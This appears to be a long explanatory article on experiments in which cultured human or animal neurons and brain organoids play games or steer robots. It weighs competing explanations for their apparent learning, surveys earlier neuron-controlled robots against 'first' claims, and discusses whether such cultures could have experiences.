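The principle is a very general mathematical framework, so no single experiment with cultures could refute it, but the claim about Pong is specific enough to test. If unpredictability is what trains the cells, they should learn much less when a miss is followed by a fixed pattern of pulses than when it is followed by random pulses of the same strength, number and duration. If both worked equally well, that would be strong evidence against the company's explanation. Another test would be to reverse the feedback, with random pulses after a hit and regular ones after a miss, which should make the cultures learn to miss.

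The original experiment cannot show whether predictability trained the cells, because the two kinds of feedback also differed in other ways that could have done so. Pulses after a miss were twice as strong and lasted 40 times as long.

Silence is another difficulty for the theory. Nothing is more predictable than no input, so a network that only avoided surprise might shut itself off from the world. This is known as the dark room problem. The silent version of Pong came close to creating this situation because a miss stopped all stimulation, yet the cultures did not learn to miss. Kagan and colleagues answer that the ball then restarted in a random direction, so missing still led to uncertainty. That may be right, but if a silent pause can count as unpredictable, it is harder to predict from the theory which feedback should fail.

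### Could ordinary plasticity explain the improvement?

Synapses change in strength all the time, a property neuroscientists call plasticity. In the best-known form, a connection from neuron A to neuron B becomes stronger if A tends to fire just before B, and weaker if A tends to fire just after it. The two neurons typically have to fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

Regular bursts after a hit make many neurons fire together and could strengthen the connections that were active at the time. Random pulses would break up such patterns. Kagan and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that regular pulses stabilise connections while random ones destabilise them. Cognitive Wonderland describes this explanation as easier to understand than free energy, which doesn't by itself show how a network changes.

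The two accounts need not conflict. *A synapse-centric account of the free energy principle* (Kappel and Tetzlaff, 2021) applies the principle to a single synapse and derives a rule in which the synapse's strength depends on spike timing. Plasticity would then be the mechanism, and free energy would describe what it achieves. It is still unclear whether researchers can use predictability to train a culture in ways the timing rule would not suggest.

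In the navigation study, feedback began only after two or four seconds of stimulation and spike counting. A plasticity rule that works over hundredths of a second cannot connect a feedback burst with spikes from several seconds earlier, unless that activity is still going on or the synapses keep some chemical trace of it.

### Training cells by stopping the pulses

Neurons can apparently learn without random feedback. For *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (2001), Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom, at the Technion in Israel, grew rat neurons on an electrode array and stimulated them with slow, regular pulses. They chose an electrode where the cells rarely responded shortly after a pulse, kept stimulating until those cells responded more often, then paused for a few minutes before starting again. Over repeated rounds, this increase tended to come sooner.

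This doesn't fit the simplest version of the free energy account very well. The pulses were regular and came from the same place, so they were about as predictable as stimulation can be, but the network changed in a way that ended them.

*Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016) offers an explanation based only on the timing rule and supports it with simulated neurons. Suppose a pulse makes an input neuron fire, which makes an output neuron fire. Because the input neuron fired first, the connection between them strengthens. If the pulses continue, the input neuron soon fires again, this time after the output neuron, and the connection weakens. But if the output neuron's spike switches off the pulses, this weakening doesn't happen. The network ends up repeating whatever stops the stimulation, without having to predict anything.

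*Neural Autopoiesis* reports a related effect in living cultures, some of which responded less and less to the stimulation in control runs. Cells that cannot stop a stimulus may come to ignore it, so badly designed feedback could make a culture harder to steer.

Stimulation avoidance would explain the results in normal Pong, because a miss brought four seconds of strong pulses and a hit only a tenth of a second of weaker ones. It does not easily explain the silent version, where a miss stopped the pulses. It may not easily explain the navigation study either, because the short bursts after a good action probably contain more pulses than the random stimulation after a bad one. If those cultures learned anyway, that suggests the cause was either predictability or strengthening by bursts.

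### Temporary changes and lucky states

Strong stimulation can make neurons more or less excitable for seconds or minutes without lasting changes to their connections. A general increase in firing is unlikely to explain the Pong result, because overall activity stayed level during play and more paddle movement was not associated with longer rallies. A temporary change in excitability in only some regions is harder to rule out.

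Even a material without cells can show similar improvement. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* mentions an experiment in which a hydrogel, a soft material made mostly of water, got better at Pong, and cites it as a reason for careful controls.

Random pulses could also help by disrupting a bad state without teaching a better one. Suppose a culture has one state in which it plays well and another in which it plays badly, and each minute it has a 5 per cent chance of switching from either one to the other. It then spends half its time in each. Now suppose that the random pulses after misses raise its chance of leaving the bad state to 20 per cent. The share of time it spends playing well rises to

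0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent

The culture's score rises from 50 to 73 per cent in five minutes. The culture has stored nothing about the game, although the rise looks just like learning on a chart. If the feedback stops, the score drifts back to 50 per cent.

The control that the navigation study lacked, feedback from another culture's run, would be useful for Pong too. Kagan and colleagues recommend something similar for future work, since the stimulation in their control conditions differed from that in the normal game. However, this control would not distinguish learning from the disruption of bad states, because both depend on the pulses arriving after errors. Three tests together would do better:

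| Explanation | Feedback from another culture's game | A fixed pattern after every miss | Feedback switched off after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | No improvement | Much less improvement | Skill lasts for a while |
| Ordinary plasticity | No improvement | May still improve | Skill lasts for a while |
| Temporary excitability | May still improve | May still improve | Skill fades within minutes |
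| Disruption of bad states | Little improvement | Still improves if the pulses are strong enough | Culture drifts back to its old mix of states |

The Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. Kagan and colleagues did not find reliable learning from one day to the next, and attributed this to the type of cell, because cortical neurons are not specialised for long-term memory. They may be right, but temporary excitability and the disruption of bad states would also produce skills that don't last overnight.

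### When software learns and the cells stay the same

A system that contains living neurons can get better at a task even if the neurons never change. In reservoir computing, as Fischer and colleagues define it, a physical system with complicated internal behaviour stays fixed, and researchers train only the program that reads its output. Other groups have used a bucket of water as the reservoir. Different inputs make different waves, and the program learns which waves belong to which input.

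Neurons can play the part of the water. This is a legitimate way to compute, and a culture may be a better reservoir than a bucket. But high accuracy in such a system is no evidence that feedback taught the cells anything. The experiments in this field differ a lot in this respect:

| Experiment | What the software learned | Did the cells have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Nothing, apart from adjusting for uneven activity | Yes, for scores to improve |
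| Grid navigation | Nothing within a trial | Yes, for scores to improve |
| Pole balancing | Which neurons to stimulate between attempts | Yes, for scores to improve |
| Doom | How to stimulate the cells and how to read them | No |
| Braille | Which letter each response belonged to | No |
| Handwritten digits | Which digit each response belonged to | No |

In the University of Bristol's Braille experiment, researchers converted a touch sensor's readings into pulses, and software learned to match the organoids' responses to letters. Accuracy averaged 61 per cent with a single organoid and 83 per cent when the responses of three were combined. The organoids received no feedback about right and wrong answers, so the result shows that different letters produced different responses, not that the organoids learned to read.

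The same approach can steer a robot. The 2025 review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* describes a robot that reached a goal in a maze while software continually adjusted how a culture's spikes translated into movement.

### How much did the software contribute to Doom?

In the Doom system, the living cells sit between two programs that can both learn. An encoder converts the game into stimulation and learns which electrodes to use, how often and how strongly. A decoder learns to convert spikes into actions such as moving, turning and attacking. Cognitive Wonderland compares this to an AI with eight buttons it can press to make the cells press one of seven others.

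In *doom-neuron*, the notes that accompany the code, Cole argues that the cells do learn. When he replaced their spikes with random ones or with none, the system learned nothing. This shows only that information has to pass through the cells, as it would through a keyboard cable, which doesn't learn.

Cole's other argument is better. He stopped the encoder from learning, and the scores still improved. However, the decoder keeps learning by default, and he doesn't say whether he froze it too. The notes also include no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

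For *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran the published code without living cells. In the 451 runs on a fast graphics processor, the player passed a modest score in 27 per cent of runs with the normal signal, 7 per cent with random noise and 8 per cent with no signal. Buntz concludes that the decoder is not simply playing by itself, but adds that a test without cells cannot show that neurons learn.

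His result also weakens Cole's first argument. A system with no neurons did better with its normal signal than with noise or silence, so a drop in performance when the signal is removed does not show that living cells are learning. The size of the gap is puzzling, because Cole's notes describe the spikes in the simulated version as already random. There were only 15 random starting conditions, and results varied greatly between them, which may explain some of the gap.

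Scientific American's claim that the cells and program together beat the program alone would matter more if published numbers supported it. Cognitive Wonderland found no such comparison and suspects that the program would do better without the cells. In the missing experiment, researchers would freeze the encoder and decoder and compare cultures that get useful feedback with cultures that get unrelated feedback, so any difference would have to come from the cells.

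### Recognising digits with one culture

*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, July 2026) shows how feedback can fail to help. The researchers, at the Dresden University of Technology, used a single culture on a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet. They shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to 4 × 4 pixels and assigned each pixel to an electrode.

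The team first recorded the culture's responses without feedback and trained a decoder to recognise the digits from them. Then they fixed the decoder and turned on feedback, a short burst at 100 Hz after a correct answer and four seconds at 5 Hz after a wrong one. If the cells learned, accuracy should have gone up. These are the best sessions for each method, and guessing would give 50 per cent:

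| How pixels became pulses | How the decoder read the spikes | Sessions tried | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of pulses in a burst | Time of first spike | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Pulse frequency | Spike counts over time | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Pulse frequency | Time of first spike | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Timing within a repeating cycle | Spike counts over time | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
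| Delay before the pulse | Time of first spike | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Accuracy rose for only one method, which had by far the most attempts. Schottlender and colleagues point out that the unequal numbers of attempts limit the comparison, and that the results apply to one culture. With four different digits, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The decoder had already reached 91.9 per cent before any feedback, so nearly all of the best result came from training software on the cells' existing responses. The task is also very easy for a computer. A handwritten zero is usually empty in the middle and a one is not, so a program could tell most of them apart by checking the central pixels.

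It is unclear whether the feedback caused the drops in accuracy, because drift in the culture's responses would also make a fixed decoder less accurate. A session with the fixed decoder and no feedback would have shown how much accuracy falls from drift alone.

Schottlender and colleagues justify their feedback with the free energy principle and call the 5 Hz stimulation unpredictable because neurons usually fire much faster. But they mention no randomness in the stimulation, and a steady 5 Hz signal would be predictable in the theory's sense of the word.

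### Organoids that learned to balance a pole

The best evidence that feedback can improve the performance of neural tissue comes from a 2026 Cell Reports study by Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Organoids grown from mouse stem cells had to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right, much like balancing a ruler on one's palm. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

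The team first stimulated individual neurons to find out which others responded. They then picked two neurons to receive the pole's angle, two to control the cart, and a separate group of 5 to 12 for training. They delivered training pulses only between attempts, and only if average performance over the last five attempts had fallen below the average over the last 20. Because of this timing, the pulses could not move the cart directly, which makes the design cleaner than the Pong experiment's.

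In "adaptive" training, a program selected which pair of neurons to stimulate and favoured pairs that had led to improvement before. Robbins compares it to an artificial coach. The team counted a 15-minute cycle as proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted over 20.5 seconds, a level that the best random controller reached only about 1 per cent of the time. The preprint gives these results, with the number of cycles worked out from its percentages:

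| Training | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with the other kinds | 21 of 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 64 of 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) and ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* both compare random training with the 46 per cent reported in the published paper. That figure comes from purely adaptive experiments, which were run later, when the team already knew what worked. It is fairer to compare the 4.4 per cent for random training with the 22.8 per cent for adaptive training, because both come from the same series of experiments. The difference is still fivefold, which is hard to dismiss as luck, although random training also stimulated five neurons at a time and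 adaptive training only two.

Random pulses after poor performance did slightly better than no pulses. The pulses may have helped by disrupting bad states, but if so, disruption alone achieves little. Which neurons were stimulated mattered much more. The free energy principle isn't needed to explain that, since the program kept searching for pulses that happened to change the tissue in a useful way.

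Part of the learning therefore took place in the program. But the rules for turning the pole's angle into pulses, and the neurons' spikes into pushes, stayed fixed, so the tissue's responses must have changed too. Organoids did best when the chosen neurons already had strong, direct connections. If an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle, the team picked different neurons.

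The improvement disappeared after a 45-minute rest, according to UC Santa Cruz, and Robbins describes the result as "short-term learning". David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, thinks lasting memory may require organoids with several brain regions.

A robot with such a short memory would need to practise again after every long break. Cortical Labs hasn't published how long the dog's culture kept anything it may have learned.

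## Was this the first robot controlled by living neurons?

No, a fish's brain steered a small wheeled robot in 2000, and cultured rat neurons were controlling one by 2002. Human neurons had operated a robot by 2009, and in 2025 a robot dog turned away from obstacles in response to signals from human brain tissue. If neurons inside a living animal count, an earlier example is from 1999, when rats moved a robotic arm through electrodes in their brains.

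A TRT Haber headline from Turkey's public broadcaster presents the Cortical Labs dog as "a first in the world of science" (*Bilim dünyasında bir ilk*). Kagan made no such claim in his statements to Nield, and WATTBA points out that a robot dog with living cells is not entirely new. A narrower claim may still be true, depending on what kind of tissue controlled the earlier robots, what information reached it, and whether it had to learn anything.

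### A lamprey's brain on wheels

The sea lamprey is an eel-like fish with large neurons that are easy to identify. A team led by Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi at Northwestern University in the US removed the brains of lamprey larvae and kept them in a cold salt solution, where the tissue can survive for weeks. These brains had their original wiring, whereas cultured neurons have to form new connections.

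The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled machine a few centimetres wide, with a light sensor on each side. *New perspectives on the dialogue between brains and machines* (Mussa-Ivaldi, Alford and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team linked it to the brain. Brighter light on one side produced faster pulses to that side of the brain, along a pathway that normally helps the fish keep its balance. The team recorded from neurons that normally trigger swimming, and the firing rate on each side set the speed of the wheel on that side.

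Most of the excitatory connections involved run from one side of the brain to the other. A light on the right therefore made neurons on the left fire faster, the left wheel sped up, and the robot turned right, towards the light. The brain didn't have to learn this. In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described imaginary vehicles of this kind, which need only two crossed wires between their sensors and wheels to seek light.

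According to Perkins's 2000 news report, *Lamprey cyborg sees the light and responds*, the experimenters tested more than 40 brains, and the robots most often approached the light. Depending on where the electrodes were, other robots moved away from the light or went in circles or spirals.

The team also tried to predict the robot's path from a formula. The most successful one was quite simple:

y(t) = W x(t) + A y(t − 1)

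x stands for the two pulse rates going into the brain, and y for the two firing rates coming out. W and A are sets of fixed numbers the team estimated from recordings. Without the last term, the formula had to be more complicated and still predicted the path less well. So the brain did a little more than relay the light signal, because its response also depended on its own activity a moment earlier.

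Sanguineti (2000) reports in *Connecting Brains to Robots* that changing the sensory input also changed how the robot responded, in both the short and long term. When the experimenters made the sensors on one side more or less sensitive, the brains tended to compensate. Lampreys also do this naturally, and can recover normal swimming after damage to their balance system.

Mussa-Ivaldi told Perkins that this was the first two-way interaction between neural tissue and a robot. The claim seems to have held up for tissue outside an animal's body.

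### Rat neurons in a dish

Steve Potter's laboratory in the US used cultures of neurons instead of whole brains. From 2001 it connected them to simulated animals, called "animats", and later to physical robots, which it called "hybrots". *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal* (DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter, 2002) describes a culture of rat cortical neurons on 60 electrodes, the same number as in the navigation study. The culture controlled a Khepera robot in a circular pen with eight infrared emitters around the edge. The robot sensed its distance from the emitters, and software translated the pattern of spikes across the electrodes into movement.

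This was a working closed loop, but the robot had no particular goal. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008), Potter's group acknowledged this about its early work and added that other animats had avoided obstacles or followed objects, but in a fixed way and without learning.

In 2004, 22 years before the Cortical Labs dog, cultured neurons steered a six-wheeled rover towards a second robot that was moving at random. Pizzi, Rossetti and colleagues describe the experiment in *A cultured human neural network operates a robotic actuator* (2009).

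Other laboratories soon built similar systems. At the University of Genoa, Novellino, D'Angelo and colleagues linked neurons from rat embryos to a mobile robot so that signals travelled in both directions, as described in *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot* (2007). Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading attracted much more publicity in 2008 with a wheeled robot called a Miabot. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the robots that avoided obstacles.

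The Reading robot measured its distance from walls with ultrasound. When it got too close, the culture of rat neurons received a pulse, and if spikes followed at a chosen electrode, the robot turned. The researchers had looked for a pair of electrodes where a pulse at one reliably produced spikes at the other, so the culture could steer the robot from the start. They also suspected that repeated use strengthened the connection. The robot sometimes turned with no wall nearby, because neurons also fire spontaneously.

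Warwick's group wrote that such neurons were being "cultured and trained to act as the brain" of a robot. *Black boxes revised*, a critical paper, quotes this as an example of how researchers in the field "are not modest about what they have achieved". The criticism seems fair here, because "trained" is a strong word for a response that the team found by searching for it.

A later experiment with rat cells comes closer to what Cortical Labs showed. In *A Novel Robot System Integrating Biological and Mechanical Intelligence* (2016), neurons from the hippocampus of rat embryos steered a wheeled robot towards pieces of yellow paper in an arena. A camera tracked the robot and the paper, software converted their positions into pulses, and the neurons' spike frequency determined the robot's direction. The robot made no correct turns before training but made some after the cells received high-frequency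 stimulation. The researchers call the improvement preliminary, and drift in the cells could produce a similar one. Still, the experiment had a physical robot, a known target position and feedback to the cells.

Some neuron-controlled robots did not have to travel. In *Robot-Embodied Neuronal Networks as an Interactive Model of Learning* (2017), Shultz, Lee and colleagues fed video signals to mouse neurons and used the neurons' output to move a robot arm. *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* describes an art project called Silent Barrage, in which a culture in Atlanta controlled 32 robots in a distant gallery. Each robot climbed up and down a column, and its height depended on how fast the cells near two electrodes were firing.

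### Human neurons, a maze and some misleading pictures

Pizzi and colleagues in Milan used human cells. These came from neural stem cells that researchers had isolated in 1999 from miscarried fetuses, whereas Cortical Labs used reprogrammed adult cells. The Milan team put 50,000 cells on a 64-electrode array, let them mature for 18 days, and connected eight electrodes to a computer.

Each of the robot's four commands had its own stimulation pattern, an arrow drawn on a grid of 8 × 8 dots. The rows stood for the eight electrodes and the columns for eight moments in time, and each arrow took 2.4 seconds to deliver. An artificial neural network learned to recognise the culture's response to each arrow after ten repetitions. If its confidence score for a new response was high enough, it sent the matching command to the robot.

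To check that the signals came from living neurons, the team added tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison that stops neurons from firing. The signals faded to noise. This rules out an electrical artefact, but it doesn't show that the cells learned anything, because the artificial network was also learning. Pizzi and colleagues believe the cells did learn.

The experiment also used no robot sensors. A computer chose the arrows, so the robot's movements did not affect what the cells received next. The Milan experiment was therefore not a closed loop, but it still disproves the claim that the 2026 dog was the first robot controlled by human neurons.

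In 2021, researchers at the University of Tokyo used cultured rat neurons to get a robot through a maze. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* describes this robot, whose software kept adjusting how spikes became movement. The software turned the culture's irregular firing into a steady signal, which kept the robot moving straight ahead. When the robot hit a wall or faced away from the goal, a pulse disturbed the culture and the steady signal broke down, so the robot changed direction. By repeating this, the robot eventually reached the goal without seeing the maze and without the cells having to learn it.

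In 2024 Tianjin University and a partner university in China announced MetaBOC, a system for connecting brain organoids to robots. Press reports credited it with avoiding obstacles, tracking targets and grasping objects. The accompanying pictures, the best known of a robot with a living brain, showed a humanoid robot with a large pink brain in its head. They were illustrations of possible future uses, and the robot probably never existed. A real organoid is far smaller than the brain shown. The universities do not seem to have published measurements of a robot controlled by an organoid, so the reported abilities remain unverified.

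### The San Diego robot dog

The closest predecessor came from the University of California San Diego and several partners in August 2025. Molokanova, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connected human brain organoids to a PuppyPi, a small four-legged robot. Their paper, *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators for disease models, stem cell maturation*, is mostly about using light to help organoids mature, and the robot was an additional demonstration.

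Neurons do not normally respond to light. Researchers can make them respond by adding a gene for a light-sensitive protein, but this changes the cells. The San Diego team left the genes alone and used graphene, a form of carbon in sheets one atom thick. The method works like this:

1. The graphene absorbs light, which gives some of its electrons extra energy.
2. These electrons shift the positively charged ions in the thin layer of liquid between the graphene and a neuron.
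3. The shift changes the voltage across the neuron's membrane.
4. If the change is large enough, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike.

The graphene flakes were about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The team either laid graphene-coated glass against a finished organoid or mixed flakes in with the cells as the organoid formed. Other light-based methods work by heating the cells, which can harm them. The coated glass stayed at about the same temperature in the light as in the dark, so heat is unlikely to explain the spikes. Organoids without graphene did not respond to the light.

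The robot's control loop began with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. When the lidar detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, the robot sent an alert over Wi-Fi to the device that held the organoids. The device then flashed blue light at them for a hundredth of a second, once a second. Software averaged their firing rate over at least eight electrodes. If the average was at least double its normal level, the robot manoeuvred to avoid the obstacle. Once the light stopped and the firing returned to normal, the robot walked forward again.

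The robot turned in all ten test trials and in none of the ten control trials, which used activity from organoids without graphene. However, all of these trials used prerecorded organoid activity. The team designed the system as a closed loop, but the robot couldn't affect a recording, so the trials mainly tested whether the software could recognise a response and make the robot turn. Molokanova and colleagues also describe strong, fast responses from living organoids, but give no success rate for a live organoid connected to a walking robot.

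Ten successes are also a small number. If the true success rate were only 74 per cent, about one in 20 sets of ten trials would still be all successes (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What took 50 milliseconds?

UC San Diego's *New Graphene Technology Matures Brain Organoids Faster, May Unlock Neurodegenerative Insights* gives a time of under 50 milliseconds for the whole loop, from obstacle to change of course. In the paper, the 50 milliseconds cover only detecting the organoid's response, generating a command, sending it to the robot and carrying it out. They exclude the lidar reading, the alert, the flash and the time the neurons took to respond. Chen and colleagues define the reaction time of such a robot as the full time from sensation to movement, and by that definition the San Diego robot's reaction time is unknown.

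The total delay was probably much longer than 50 milliseconds, because a firing rate takes time to measure. If each of eight electrodes normally detects five spikes a second, together they detect an average of two in 50 milliseconds, and a doubled rate would mean four. But random variation alone would produce four or more in about one window out of seven, or roughly three false alarms a second. The control trials had no false alarms, so the software probably averaged over a longer period, and the 50 milliseconds started after that. This reasoning would not apply if the organoids fired much faster than in the example.

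Even a reaction time of a second or two would be shorter than a step in the navigation study. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because those steps included feedback and the San Diego team did not try to train its organoids.

### Turning away and steering towards

The San Diego organoid could send the robot only one signal in these trials, that the light had come on. The avoidance manoeuvre was always the same, much like a reflex, and a wire from the lidar to the motors would have worked just as well. The university says that the organoids' ability to change their networks "offers a huge advantage over computer chips". The robot trials did not test this, because they relied on a response that the organoid already had before the robot moved.

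Steering to a goal requires more than avoiding obstacles, because the robot has to turn different ways in different situations and make several suitable movements in a row. A robot that only avoids obstacles will reach a target by accident, if at all. But a robot that gets a new reading of the target's direction at every step can correct a wrong turn at the next step.

That doesn't necessarily make the neurons' task much harder. The lamprey robot approached a light using what were effectively two reflexes, one for each side. Three are enough to respond to cues for left, ahead or right. The more important difference is one Chen and colleagues draw between robots that use only a network's existing responses and robots that depend on changes in the network. The 2026 dog went well beyond the San Diego robot if its cells had to learn which way to turn. If they responded correctly from the start,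 it was closer to a version of the lamprey robot with human cells and legs.

### Which "first" claims hold?

The main robots compare as follows:

| Robot | Tissue | What it sensed | How spikes moved it | Did the tissue have to learn? | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, 2000 | Whole lamprey brain | Light on each side | Firing rate set wheel speed | No, but it adapted | Paths towards or away from light |
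| Potter's group, 2002 | Rat culture | Distance to infrared emitters | Pattern of spikes set movement | No set goal | Activity and movement |
| Reading, 2008 | Rat culture | Distance to walls | Spikes after a pulse caused a turn | No | Turns near walls and elsewhere |
| Milan, 2009 | Human culture | Nothing | Software recognised four responses | No, software learned | Correct recognitions |
| Yellow-paper robot, 2016 | Rat culture | Positions from a camera | Spike frequency set direction | Apparently | Correct turns |
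| Tokyo, 2021 | Rat culture | Collisions and wrong headings | Software made a steady signal | No, software learned | Reaching the maze's goal |
| San Diego, 2025 | Human organoids | Obstacle ahead | Doubled firing rate caused a turn | No | Ten trials with recordings |
| Cortical Labs, 2026 | Human culture | Not public | Not public | Not public | Nothing public |

The Cortical Labs dog was not the first robot controlled by living neurons, cultured neurons or human neurons. It also wasn't the first to reach a target using neurons, since the 2004 rover and the robots of 2016 and 2021 had done so with rat cells. Researchers in San Diego had already linked human neural tissue to a robot dog.

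Zhou and colleagues make a separate claim for their simulated agent, calling their study the first large-scale search for the best way to encode information for a living culture that navigates in a closed loop. This is plausible, since none of the robots above involved a search anywhere near as large as 1,296 configurations, but it does not make the physical dog the first robot controlled by living neurons.

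The dog does seem to have been the first publicly reported four-legged robot steered to a target by human neurons outside a body. This claim rests on press reports, and it could prove wrong if Tianjin University shows that one of its organoids had already guided a legged robot to a target.

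## Could the cells have experiences, and who oversees their use?

The cells that steered the robot dog very probably feel nothing, though no accepted test could confirm this. Ethics committees typically check how researchers obtain human cells, but few rules address what a company may later do with a living culture, such as connecting it to a robot.

### Responding, pursuing a goal and feeling

A culture responds to input if pulses change its firing, which nobody disputes happens. It pursues a goal, in a minimal sense, if it adjusts its activity in ways that bring about a particular result. The navigation study offers some evidence of this, but not proof. A culture feels something only if there is something it is like to be that culture, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness.

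A system can respond to its surroundings and pursue a goal without feeling anything. A thermostat responds to the temperature, and the DQN learned to reach food, but hardly anyone thinks that either has experiences. Even people can respond to things without consciously experiencing them. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects they report not seeing, which is called blindsight.

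This is harder to follow because some writers call basic responsiveness "minimal consciousness" and goal-directed activity "functional consciousness". In that vocabulary, a culture could already be conscious without feeling anything. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) note this usage in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, which sets out the consensus of a group of scientists, philosophers and lawyers. They give most moral weight to sentience, which they define as the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences.

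### The dispute over "sentience"

The 2022 Pong paper used the word "sentience" in its title, and Kagan and colleagues defined it in the text as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition doesn't require feeling, so the DQN is arguably sentient too, since it receives a sensor reading and adapts to the results of its actions.

Thirty researchers objected in the journal that had published the paper. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the paper's key claim that a single layer of neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". They also defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists as legitimate.

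Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", claiming less than its everyday meaning. They pointed out that "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings in the free energy literature. They had added a clear definition of sentience after comments on an early version of the original paper. They denied trying to create media attention, but agreed that the field needs shared terms and suggested that papers include glossaries. They also conceded that their introduction had left out some earlier work the critics named.

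The reply is fair about the paper's text, but most people who see a title never reach the definition. The Ethics Blog, published at Uppsala University, makes the similar point that the team meant something very technical, which was not what attracted attention. "Adaptive" would have described the claimed result just as well. Kagan has since put his name to the 2026 consensus paper, which uses "sentience" in the ordinary sense of being able to feel good or bad. Readers therefore have to check which meaning applies each time the word appears.

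### Why these cultures probably feel nothing

Small size is a fairly weak argument against the cells having experiences. A culture of 200,000 neurons has more than a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. A honeybee has about a million, and Ishida and colleagues count bees as plausible candidates for sentience.

The cells' organisation is a better argument against their having experiences. The human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. Circuits that link the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with the cortex seem to matter much more for consciousness, as *Playing Brains* points out. A fly's brain also has an elaborate structure, inherited from ancestors that had to find food and avoid danger, whereas the neurons on a chip connect largely by chance.

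Pain probably needs even more specific wiring. Many scientists think a fetus may be able to feel pain from about 22 to 24 weeks, when signals from the body can reach the cortex through the spinal cord and thalamus, according to *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*. Others put the date at 12 to 18 weeks, when the first fibres from the thalamus arrive just below the cortex. The cultures in the navigation study had no thalamus, no spinal cord and no body to send signals of injury.

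*Playing Brains* reports that cortical neurons grown for two and a half months resemble those of a fetus at 19 to 24 weeks, which is close to the possible start of pain. The resemblance is in the cells' stage of development and doesn't mean that they have formed a pathway for pain. Ishida and colleagues note that even organoids, which have more structure than a thin layer of cells, do not mature beyond the equivalent of parts of an early prenatal brain.

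### Reasons for caution

The cells' human origin is by itself a poor reason to expect them to have feelings. A human neuron in a dish is no more obviously conscious than a mouse neuron, and a culture does not copy its donor's memories or personality. Human origin matters more for what the cells could develop into, because the human brain is the only neural tissue that everyone agrees can support rich experience.

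Cultures that steer an agent in a closed loop have both inputs and outputs. This weakens an older argument, once made by some ethicists, that lab-grown neural tissue was of little moral concern because it had neither. The input is still tiny, consisting of three possible sensor readings and two kinds of feedback, while even an insect's body supplies a constant stream of signals. If a robot dog supplied the same three readings, the demonstration would look more lifelike, but the cells would receive nothing new.

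Lab-grown brain tissue is also surviving longer. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that a Harvard-led team kept brain organoids alive for five years, beating the previous record of 694 days, and that the organoids continued to mature. Other researchers have joined several organoids together to model the pathways that carry pain signals. Cortical Labs uses neither method in its thin cultures, but reassurances based on what a 90-day-old layer of cells lacks may not apply to the products a company sells in ten years.

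Growing the cells in a flat layer doesn't rule out experiences either. Ishida and colleagues place layers and organoids on a spectrum, and some treatments give a layer fairly complex activity. The shape of the tissue matters less than how its cells connect and what they can do.

### What theories of consciousness imply

Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, and the main candidates disagree about cultures. The last column below applies each theory to a thin culture like those in the navigation study:

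| Theory | What it requires | Would the culture be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Information that many specialised systems share, such as perception, memory and planning | No, it has no such systems |
| Higher-order | Awareness of one's own mental states | No, nothing suggests it has any |
| Integrated information | A physical structure whose parts affect one another as a unified whole | Possibly, to a very small degree |
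| Predictive processing, in one version | A complex hierarchy of predictions about the body and the world | Unlikely at this size |
| Biological naturalism | Life, and probably more | It meets one requirement |

Integrated information theory gives the most surprising answer. It concerns how cells are connected and not what they achieve, so learning to find food would be largely beside the point. An untrained culture could score as high as a trained one. Measuring the score is another matter. To find out how unified a system is, one has to compare the whole with the various ways of cutting it into parts. Sixty elements can form two groups in

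2⁵⁹ − 1 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷

ways. A computer that checked a billion of these a second would need 18 years, and sixty is only the number of electrodes.

Biological naturalism is the view that only living things can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth uses this view to question whether ordinary computers could be conscious, and suggests that conscious artefacts may have to be closer to biological systems. A culture of brain cells is much closer than any program. But a supporter of the view could still object that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, whereas a pump or a person feeds the culture regardless of what it does.

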